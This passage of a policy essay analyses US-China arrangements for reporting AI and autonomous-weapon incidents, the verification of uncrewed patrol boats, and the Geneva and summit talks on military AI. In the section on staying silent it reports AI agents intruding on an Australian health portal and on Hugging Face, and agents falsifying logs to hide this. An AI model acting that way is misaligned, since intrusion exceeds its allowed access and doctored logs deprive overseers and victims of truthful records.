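Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mostly described civilian incidents. The consultant Paul Triolo thinks the likely trigger is an AI agent that accesses websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two governments to focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, would include deliberate attacks that use AI, and wants both leaders told quickly about anything involving nuclear command.

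This channel is poorly suited to handling a shot from a patrol boat, because Bessent and He lead the talks and their staffs deal with trade and finance. A warning from a naval duty officer would take far longer than 45 minutes to pass through two finance bureaucracies. Jiang, who wrote the Chinese half of the September article on human control for Brookings, has proposed a military hotline, which would reach people who can order ships to hold fire. Beijing has been more likely to leave such lines unanswered when relations are bad, so the proposal would need the duty to acknowledge receipt more than it needs new equipment.

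The two militaries already have forums for negotiating this. Their crisis communications group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026, and their maritime safety group in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). They were also working on a memorandum on preventing accidents, but progress was slow because American officials disagreed about it. Adding the six entries to that memorandum would probably be quicker than waiting for the Treasury's channel to gain a military branch.

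It is unclear whether the promised AI exchange took place. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November, but no account of it appears to have been published by early December. The presidents did discuss AI when they met in China that month. Bessent said they agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Even if the exchange took place in private, there is no public sign that the channel is working yet.

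### Staying silent

A government can only report an incident it knows about, and a company may learn of an AI incident first. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health data portal. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days later. The dates don't show when OpenAI noticed the intrusion, so the delay may reflect slow detection, slow disclosure or both. Australia is an American ally, and nobody treated the breach as an attack. If the portal had belonged to the Chinese military, it might have found the agent during those 84 days and taken the intrusion for an American attack.

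The owner of an AI system may learn that it caused an incident only after the victim has disclosed it. Hugging Face, an AI platform, disclosed on 16 July that it had been attacked. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. VOA reports that the agents tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs. An officer who filled in the incident message from those logs would have unknowingly sent false information. Triolo says that both governments would first have to require major AI companies to report serious incidents at home, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other.

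Even a government that knows what happened may prefer to keep quiet. Let *A* be the cost of admitting the incident, in embarrassment, compensation and knowledge given to an enemy. Let *B* be the cost if the other side finds out for itself, and *q* the chance that it does. Admission is the better choice only if:

q × B > A, or q > A / B

If *A* is 10 and *B* is 40, a government that considers only its own interests will report an incident when the chance of discovery is above 25%. A ship's crew knows immediately when it is under fire, so the owner of the patrol boat gains nothing from silence. An intrusion into a computer network may have only a 10% chance of being discovered, in which case the government responsible does better by staying silent. Governments will therefore tend to report incidents involving ships and aircraft but leave many software incidents unreported, including intrusions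 into nuclear command, where the victim's mistake would be worst.

States can change this calculation by making admission less damaging. American pilots who break a flying rule by accident can usually avoid a penalty if they report it to a safety programme within ten days. Two governments could likewise promise not to impose sanctions over an incident that the owner reports within a day. If that cut *A* to 3, reporting would be the better choice whenever the chance of discovery was above 7.5%. The promise would have to exclude deliberate acts, and the two sides would argue about which acts were deliberate.

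### Claiming an accident falsely

A government that had ordered the act would want the same leniency. The balloon case shows how hard such claims are to judge. China called the balloon a civilian weather-research craft that had drifted off course, while the United States called it a surveillance craft. But in September 2023 Mark Milley, America's most senior military officer, said that high winds had probably carried it over the country. If both American statements are right, China lied about the balloon's purpose but told the truth about its route.

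Separate entries help with this because the other side can test each claim individually. If a sender writes "gun disabled at 06:17" and the boat fires at 06:20, the other side knows the entry was false. The entry on whether anyone gave an order is much harder to test. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, wrote that it is unclear how Beijing or Washington would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure. A message can't provide that assurance by itself, but the sender can combine it with something the other side can see, such as the withdrawal of every similar boat, or an agent's owner shutting down the servers it runs on.

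Shoker and colleagues suggest that developers disclose flaws in their systems in advance, so that if one later causes an incident, the claim of a malfunction is more believable. This works best for flaws that sound harmless, such as a camera that confuses fishing floats with mines, because a navy won't publish a flaw that would let an enemy trigger or blind its boats. A cynical government could also disclose a flaw to use it as an excuse, so the disclosure should include a repair date, after which the excuse would no longer hold.

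Records of past messages provide another check on claims that an incident was accidental. Suppose a navy with 200 boats reports one unexplained approach a year, then four in a month, all beside the same reef. The other side could doubt that these were accidents without inspecting any software. A government that repeatedly tested a rival and blamed malfunctions would run out of credible excuses fairly soon.

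Hiding evidence can also hurt a government for years. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, killing 269 people, the Soviet navy secretly recovered the flight recorders. Moscow denied having them until 1992, apparently because the recordings did not support its claim that the aircraft had been spying. An owner that holds the only data from its boat will also be tempted to hide it. States could reduce this temptation by agreeing that each boat will send a sealed copy of its log ashore while it operates, and that the other side's incident desk will hold a digital fingerprint of the log. The fingerprint would expose any later change to the log without revealing its contents, but it would not expose entries that were already false when the boat recorded them.

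## What can be checked and what states have accepted

A sealed log can help settle an argument about a past incident. The southern navy would also like to know beforehand whether the northern boats will operate as their government has promised. Verification means checking that another party is keeping an agreement. An autonomous boat's code, like nuclear warning software, has no outward sign that a satellite could count.

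### Why nobody can count software

Cold War negotiators also had to regulate some things that were hidden. A satellite photograph shows a missile silo but not how many warheads the missile carries. Under the counting rule in the SALT II treaty of 1979, if a country had ever tested a type of missile with several separately aimed warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying them. The other side could watch the tests on radar, so it didn't need to inspect the missiles. The treaty never formally entered into force, but both sides largely observed it for several years.

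An outsider can learn much less from code. If the northern state let southern inspectors read everything on a boat's computer, they would learn how to fool its classifier, which is reason enough for the northern navy to refuse. They might still not know how the boat would behave, because a modern classifier consists largely of millions of numbers that even its designers can't read as rules. The owner could also load a new version the next morning. A digital fingerprint, like the one proposed for sealed logs, would reveal the change, but every harmless repair to the software would alter it too. The boat might also carry a second, uninspected computer.

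During UN talks on autonomous weapons in September 2026, Turkey said for the record that nothing in the final report should require states to share source code or training data, according to a UN transcript. An earlier draft of the report had not included either requirement.

Even after an attack, public information doesn't always establish how far people were involved, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). CNAS's 2024 report separated what a rival could readily verify about an uncrewed craft from what it could not.

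| A rival can check | A rival mostly can't check |
|---|---|
| Position, speed and course | Whether software or a remote operator is in control |
| Markings and lights | When the craft would fire in an emergency |
| Radio calls and digital broadcasts | How the owner would react to losing the craft |
| Whether some craft are armed, and with what | Whether a craft carries nuclear weapons |
| Everyday behaviour near other craft | Who owns or operates the craft |
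| The number of craft in view | The total number in an area |

The last row is a problem for advance notices based on numbers. If the northern navy announced fifty boats and the southern navy saw thirty, it couldn't tell whether the other twenty had stayed in port or were too small to detect.

CNAS doesn't always follow its own division. It proposes banning nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed craft, although the presence of such weapons is in the right-hand column. An expert CNAS interviewed also warned that the ban might conflict with the Pentagon's policy of not discussing whether a particular ship or aircraft carries nuclear weapons.

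### Promising conduct instead of code

A government can avoid much of the problem by promising something its rival can observe. The distances and times below are illustrative.

| Purpose | Promise about software | Promise about conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid alarming a warship | The boat doesn't treat foreign warships as targets in peacetime | The boat stays at least 500 metres away |
| Keep a person reachable | An officer supervises the boat | Someone answers a radio call within 60 seconds |
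| Make a lost link safe | The boat has a safe fallback mode | A boat that loses its link stops within two minutes |
| End an exchange of fire | The software limits automatic fire | Both sides' boats withdraw two miles after any shot |

Radar is enough to check the distance rule. To check the rule on lost links, the southern navy would also need the boat to broadcast that its link had failed.

Car regulators learned the value of observing machines in ordinary use. Volkswagen had programmed its diesel cars to recognise laboratory emissions tests and pollute less during them. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2014 by measuring exhaust emissions on the road, without reading the cars' code.

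Observation at sea takes longer to build confidence. If two navies' boats met 2,000 times in a year without a breach, the true rate of breaches could still be as high as 0.15% per meeting, at 95% confidence. If the owner updated the software every month, each version would be observed in only about 167 meetings, and the upper limit would rise to 1.8%.

Years of good seamanship in ordinary meetings also can't show how the boats would respond to something that never happens there, such as being fired on. And an owner could keep a second, more aggressive setting for the week before a war.

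A version of the SALT II counting rule would help. States could treat every boat of a class as autonomous if any boat of that class could attack without approval. The September talks in Geneva took a similar approach to defining autonomous weapons. According to the United Nations transcript, their chair recorded that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its designers' purpose or its main function. A boat could therefore count as autonomous even while an officer is steering it. But the rule would depend on owners declaring what their boats can do, because a trial of autonomous targeting looks like any other trial, whereas a missile test shows up on radar.

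### Sharing tests and their results

Two navies could agree on a minimum set of tests for any armed autonomous boat. The tests might require its software to hold fire when faced with thunder, fishing floats, a jammed data link or a warning shot across the bow. Neither navy could verify that the other had run the tests, but each would have reason to run them because neither wants its own boat to start a war by mistake. Engineers on each side would also learn about failures the other had already found.

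The main objection to sharing test methods is that testing also makes weapons more effective. If a navy shares its methods, an adversary could use them to build a classifier that better tells warships from fishing boats, and so waste fewer missiles in a later war.

There is a nuclear precedent for sharing safety measures with a rival. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, publicly described the electronic locks that the United States was fitting to its nuclear weapons, partly to encourage the Soviet Union to do something similar. But a lock prevents unauthorised use without making the warhead more accurate, whereas testing an AI system may improve both its restraint and its accuracy. The precedent therefore applies best to tests in which the correct response is to hold fire. Navies could share those tests and keep their tests of hit rates secret, though the two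 kinds of test overlap wherever both depend on the same classifier.

Better testing would also change how a victim interprets a shot. If it made the autonomous systems in the earlier example as reliable as crewed ships, a shot would be 96% likely to be deliberate instead of 70%. A government that retaliates when that likelihood exceeds 80% would then retaliate for the 450 real attacks and, wrongly, for the 19 remaining accidents. Testing therefore makes incident messages more valuable, because each remaining accident is more likely to provoke retaliation.

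Whether to share also depends on how soon a government expects to fight. Sharing reduces accidents every year but puts the government at a disadvantage only if there is a war, and by then the rival might have improved its testing anyway. A government that thinks war is close will probably prefer its rival's boats to be unreliable, even though an unreliable boat might start the war.

Disclosing test procedures is easier than disclosing results. A navy could announce who approves a new version, how many simulated encounters it must pass and whether every update triggers a new round. It should keep the full list of scenarios secret, because a rival could see from it which situations the boat has never faced. Good procedures don't guarantee that anyone will act on the results. Before the shootings of 2003, exercises had repeatedly exposed the weakness of Patriot's system for identifying friendly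 aircraft.

After an incident, the boat's owner would choose which parts of its log to release, and would probably leave out how the classifier worked. A neutral body might be allowed to read more. ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, analysed the Korean airliner's flight recordings in 1993, after Russia handed them over almost ten years after the shootdown. Such analysis can improve later rules, but it would almost never arrive in time to calm the crisis.

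### China's doubts about inspections

China has a mixed record of supporting verification, according to CNAS, which relies on work by the Chinese arms control scholar Tong Zhao. Chinese officials tend to think inspections favour the stronger side, because the weaker side depends more on secrecy. Some Chinese experts also believe the United States misused arms control verification to open up Soviet society. Western governments often see inspections as a way to build trust, while China tends to want trust first. China also prefers multilateral arrangements to bilateral ones.

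China's past agreements fit that description fairly well. In 1997, after relations along the former Soviet border had improved, China, Russia and three Central Asian states agreed to limit their forces near the border and allow inspections. China also accepts international inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A demand that Chinese officers let Americans inspect a patrol boat's computer would raise nearly every Chinese objection.

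Rules about conduct avoid some of these objections, because each navy can observe the other from its own ships and aircraft. The inequality remains, because the side with better satellites and sensors will document more breaches by the other. If the two navies exchanged their recordings at a private annual review, China would at least see the evidence against it. A multilateral body could handle disputed logs, which would suit China's preference but probably be slower.

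### The declaration and the summits

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. More than fifty governments have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. The declaration covers military AI in general, including software that never controls a weapon. It calls for legal reviews, senior oversight of high-consequence uses, testing throughout a system's life, and the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways.

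The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy calls for the ability to deactivate malfunctioning systems, which would help with an uncrewed boat that is out of control. But it has no rules on how the boat should behave near a foreign warship or whom its owner should warn. The first version, from February 2023, called for human control over nuclear decisions, but the revised version from November 2023 left this out. Presidents Biden and Xi made a narrower statement on nuclear weapons in November 2024.

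A separate series of summits on responsible military AI began in The Hague in 2023 and continued in Seoul in 2024. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the final text. They included South Korea, Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine, according to a Reuters report carried by Asia Financial. The United States and China did not sign. The same report states that China endorsed neither of the earlier texts, but China had joined the modest "call to action" in The Hague.

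The 2026 text has twenty principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments, testing and training. States should also share information about their national oversight "where consistent with national security," an exception that each government can interpret for itself. None of the reported principles concerns encounters between rival forces.

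About sixty states had endorsed the Seoul text, so support fell as the text became more specific. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some governments were uneasy about endorsing more concrete policies, even ones that weren't legally binding. Delegates also blamed tension between the United States and Europe, so the drop doesn't reflect only opposition to the principles.

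The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" between restricting military AI and falling behind their adversaries. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does. The dilemma applies to a limit on how fast a boat may return fire, since the slower boat may sink, but not to a rule against collisions or a test for false alarms, which a navy would want even if its rival had neither.

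### The talks in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), adopted in 1980, restricts weapons such as mines, incendiary devices and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties, which include the United States, Russia and China, decide by consensus. If each party independently had a 1% chance of objecting to a proposal, all 128 would agree only 28% of the time.

A group of experts spent thirty days over three years preparing elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. It adopted them by consensus in September 2026, and in November the parties met to decide what to do with them. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* records that Russia, at a preparatory meeting two months before the November meeting, repeated that existing law is enough and added that such weapons may even reduce harm in war.

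The United States also considers existing law sufficient and prefers guidelines. Cyprus Mail's *US and Russia resist binding rules on AI weapons* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Washington proposed five years of talks towards a non-binding agreement.

States that want a treaty argue that general rules leave too much to interpretation. Austria warned in September that many different national approaches could undermine the law, and that more discussion without a mandate to negotiate would not resolve the remaining disputes. The International Committee of the Red Cross argues that it is hard to predict and limit what autonomous weapons will do, so existing rules don't deal adequately with the danger to civilians. Besides its proposed ban on targeting people, it wants to limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature (ICRC, 2026).

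Both arguments have some merit. Existing law forbids attacks on civilians by machines as well as by soldiers, but it doesn't specify how long an autonomous weapon may operate alone or how closely a person must supervise it. A treaty could settle those questions, though software would still be difficult to verify.

Estimates of support for a treaty vary because they count different things. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) counts 76 states that wanted the convention to move to negotiations, 70 of which are parties to it. Edwards's *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (2026) reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 states that favour binding rules in some forum. In October, 163 states backed a UN resolution calling for an instrument, though not all of them wanted it to be binding.

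Reuters reported that France, Germany and Britain proposed negotiating an instrument while leaving open whether it would be legally binding, which explains why France and Germany appear on both sides in press reports.

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day of the November conference by demanding that observers speak only at the end, and no other state supported it, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays *The Guardian*, reports that diplomats accused Russia of deliberate obstruction but thought the Americans were looking for a compromise. China was among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one.

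Early on Saturday, 21 November, the parties agreed to give the expert group two years to elaborate an instrument by consensus and recommend its legal force. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference chose a weaker verb. The Red Cross called the result a missed opportunity. According to A News, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible.

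A binding protocol by 2028 looks unlikely, since any party can still block it and two of the strongest military powers object. *The Guardian*'s claim that the convention has produced no new weapons law in thirty years is roughly right, apart from a 2003 protocol on clearing unexploded munitions. Supporters could negotiate outside the convention, as states did for the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, and as Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) recommended. Those treaties have discouraged some use of the weapons even by states that didn't join. But a new treaty wouldn't bind either navy at the reef if their states stayed out of it.

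### What the Geneva text leaves out

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's December 2025 draft, contains nothing on escalation, signalling between rivals, or behaviour in a crisis. It mentions "unintended engagements", but the remedies are better training, clearer displays and guidance for a state's own personnel. It encourages states to exchange practices on legal reviews, voluntarily and within the limits of secrecy. It also requires them to investigate incidents that may have broken the law of war. These investigations are internal, so a state would have no duty to tell a rival about them. They also would not cover a peacetime collision.

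Some of the draft's limits could still slow escalation. The draft says states should restrict how long an autonomous weapon operates, where it goes and how many engagements it carries out on its own. A patrol boat limited to five engagements would have something close to the automatic pause described earlier. The draft also calls for a way to deactivate the weapon in good time. But these measures are meant to protect civilians and keep attacks lawful, and a state wouldn't have to disclose its limits to a rival.

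The version adopted in September seems to have moved further from addressing crisis behaviour. Human Rights Watch says changes demanded by states including Russia and the United States narrowed its scope from international law as a whole to humanitarian law, which governs conduct within a war. The narrower scope excludes the law on whether a state may use force at all, including the UN Charter's rule on self-defence. The final text also dropped references to predictability and to traceability, which could have supported a duty to keep records explaining why a boat fired.

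Turkey's statement suggests how some governments will apply the text to self-defence. Turkey said one paragraph did not rule out autonomous self-protection functions if a person had authorised the mission's parameters in advance. On that reading, a boat that automatically returned fire under a standing instruction could comply fully with the text and still take part in a flash war.

The American position doesn't prevent Washington from accepting rules on encounters. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union wanted specific rules about distances, signals and mock attacks, even though they didn't think the law of the sea had failed. A government can consistently hold that existing law is sufficient in war and that its captains need more detailed instructions in peacetime.

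### Small rules and easy exits

A government can issue a declaration without anyone else's consent, and two navies can make an agreement without the ratification that a treaty often requires. CNAS argues that small rules gain legitimacy when states attach them to existing ones, and that early adopters can turn a practice into an expectation. The new US–China channel for AI incidents is an arrangement of this kind.

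The fastest nuclear precedent is a pair of American and Soviet pledges made eight days apart in 1991. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines and withdraw others from overseas. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps on 5 October. The pledges needed no treaty, and thousands of weapons left service. But they included no means of verification, and American officials later doubted that Russia had kept all of its promises.

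That precedent applies only partly to uncrewed boats. Both leaders in 1991 already wanted fewer of these weapons, partly because Moscow might lose control of its own as the Soviet Union broke up. The American and Chinese navies want more uncrewed craft, so they are more likely to copy each other's rules on distance or radio calls, which take no boats out of service.

Small rules also carry risks. CNAS warns that negotiations can use up trust, that a breach of one measure may weaken compliance with the others, and that a government in a crisis might cite a breach to justify escalating. Suppose the two navies have agreed to stay 500 metres apart and a northern boat with a faulty sensor comes within 450. The southern government might have ignored this if there were no rule, but now it has a documented violation and perhaps a public that expects a response. An agreement should therefore set out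 what happens after a minor breach, such as an explanation within a day and discussion at the next review.

Because small rules are easy to make, they are also easy to drop. INCSEA requires six months' written notice before either side can leave, while under the CNAS plan a government could suspend its declaration on uncrewed craft at any time. Governments can leave treaties too. The United States left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, but that withdrawal also took six months, which gave other governments time to prepare.

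The informal halt to nuclear testing that began in 1958 ended much faster. The Soviet Union announced at the end of August 1961 that it would resume testing, and exploded a bomb on 1 September. It must have started preparing the test site well before the announcement. A navy could abandon a rule on when its boats may fire just by sending them new software.
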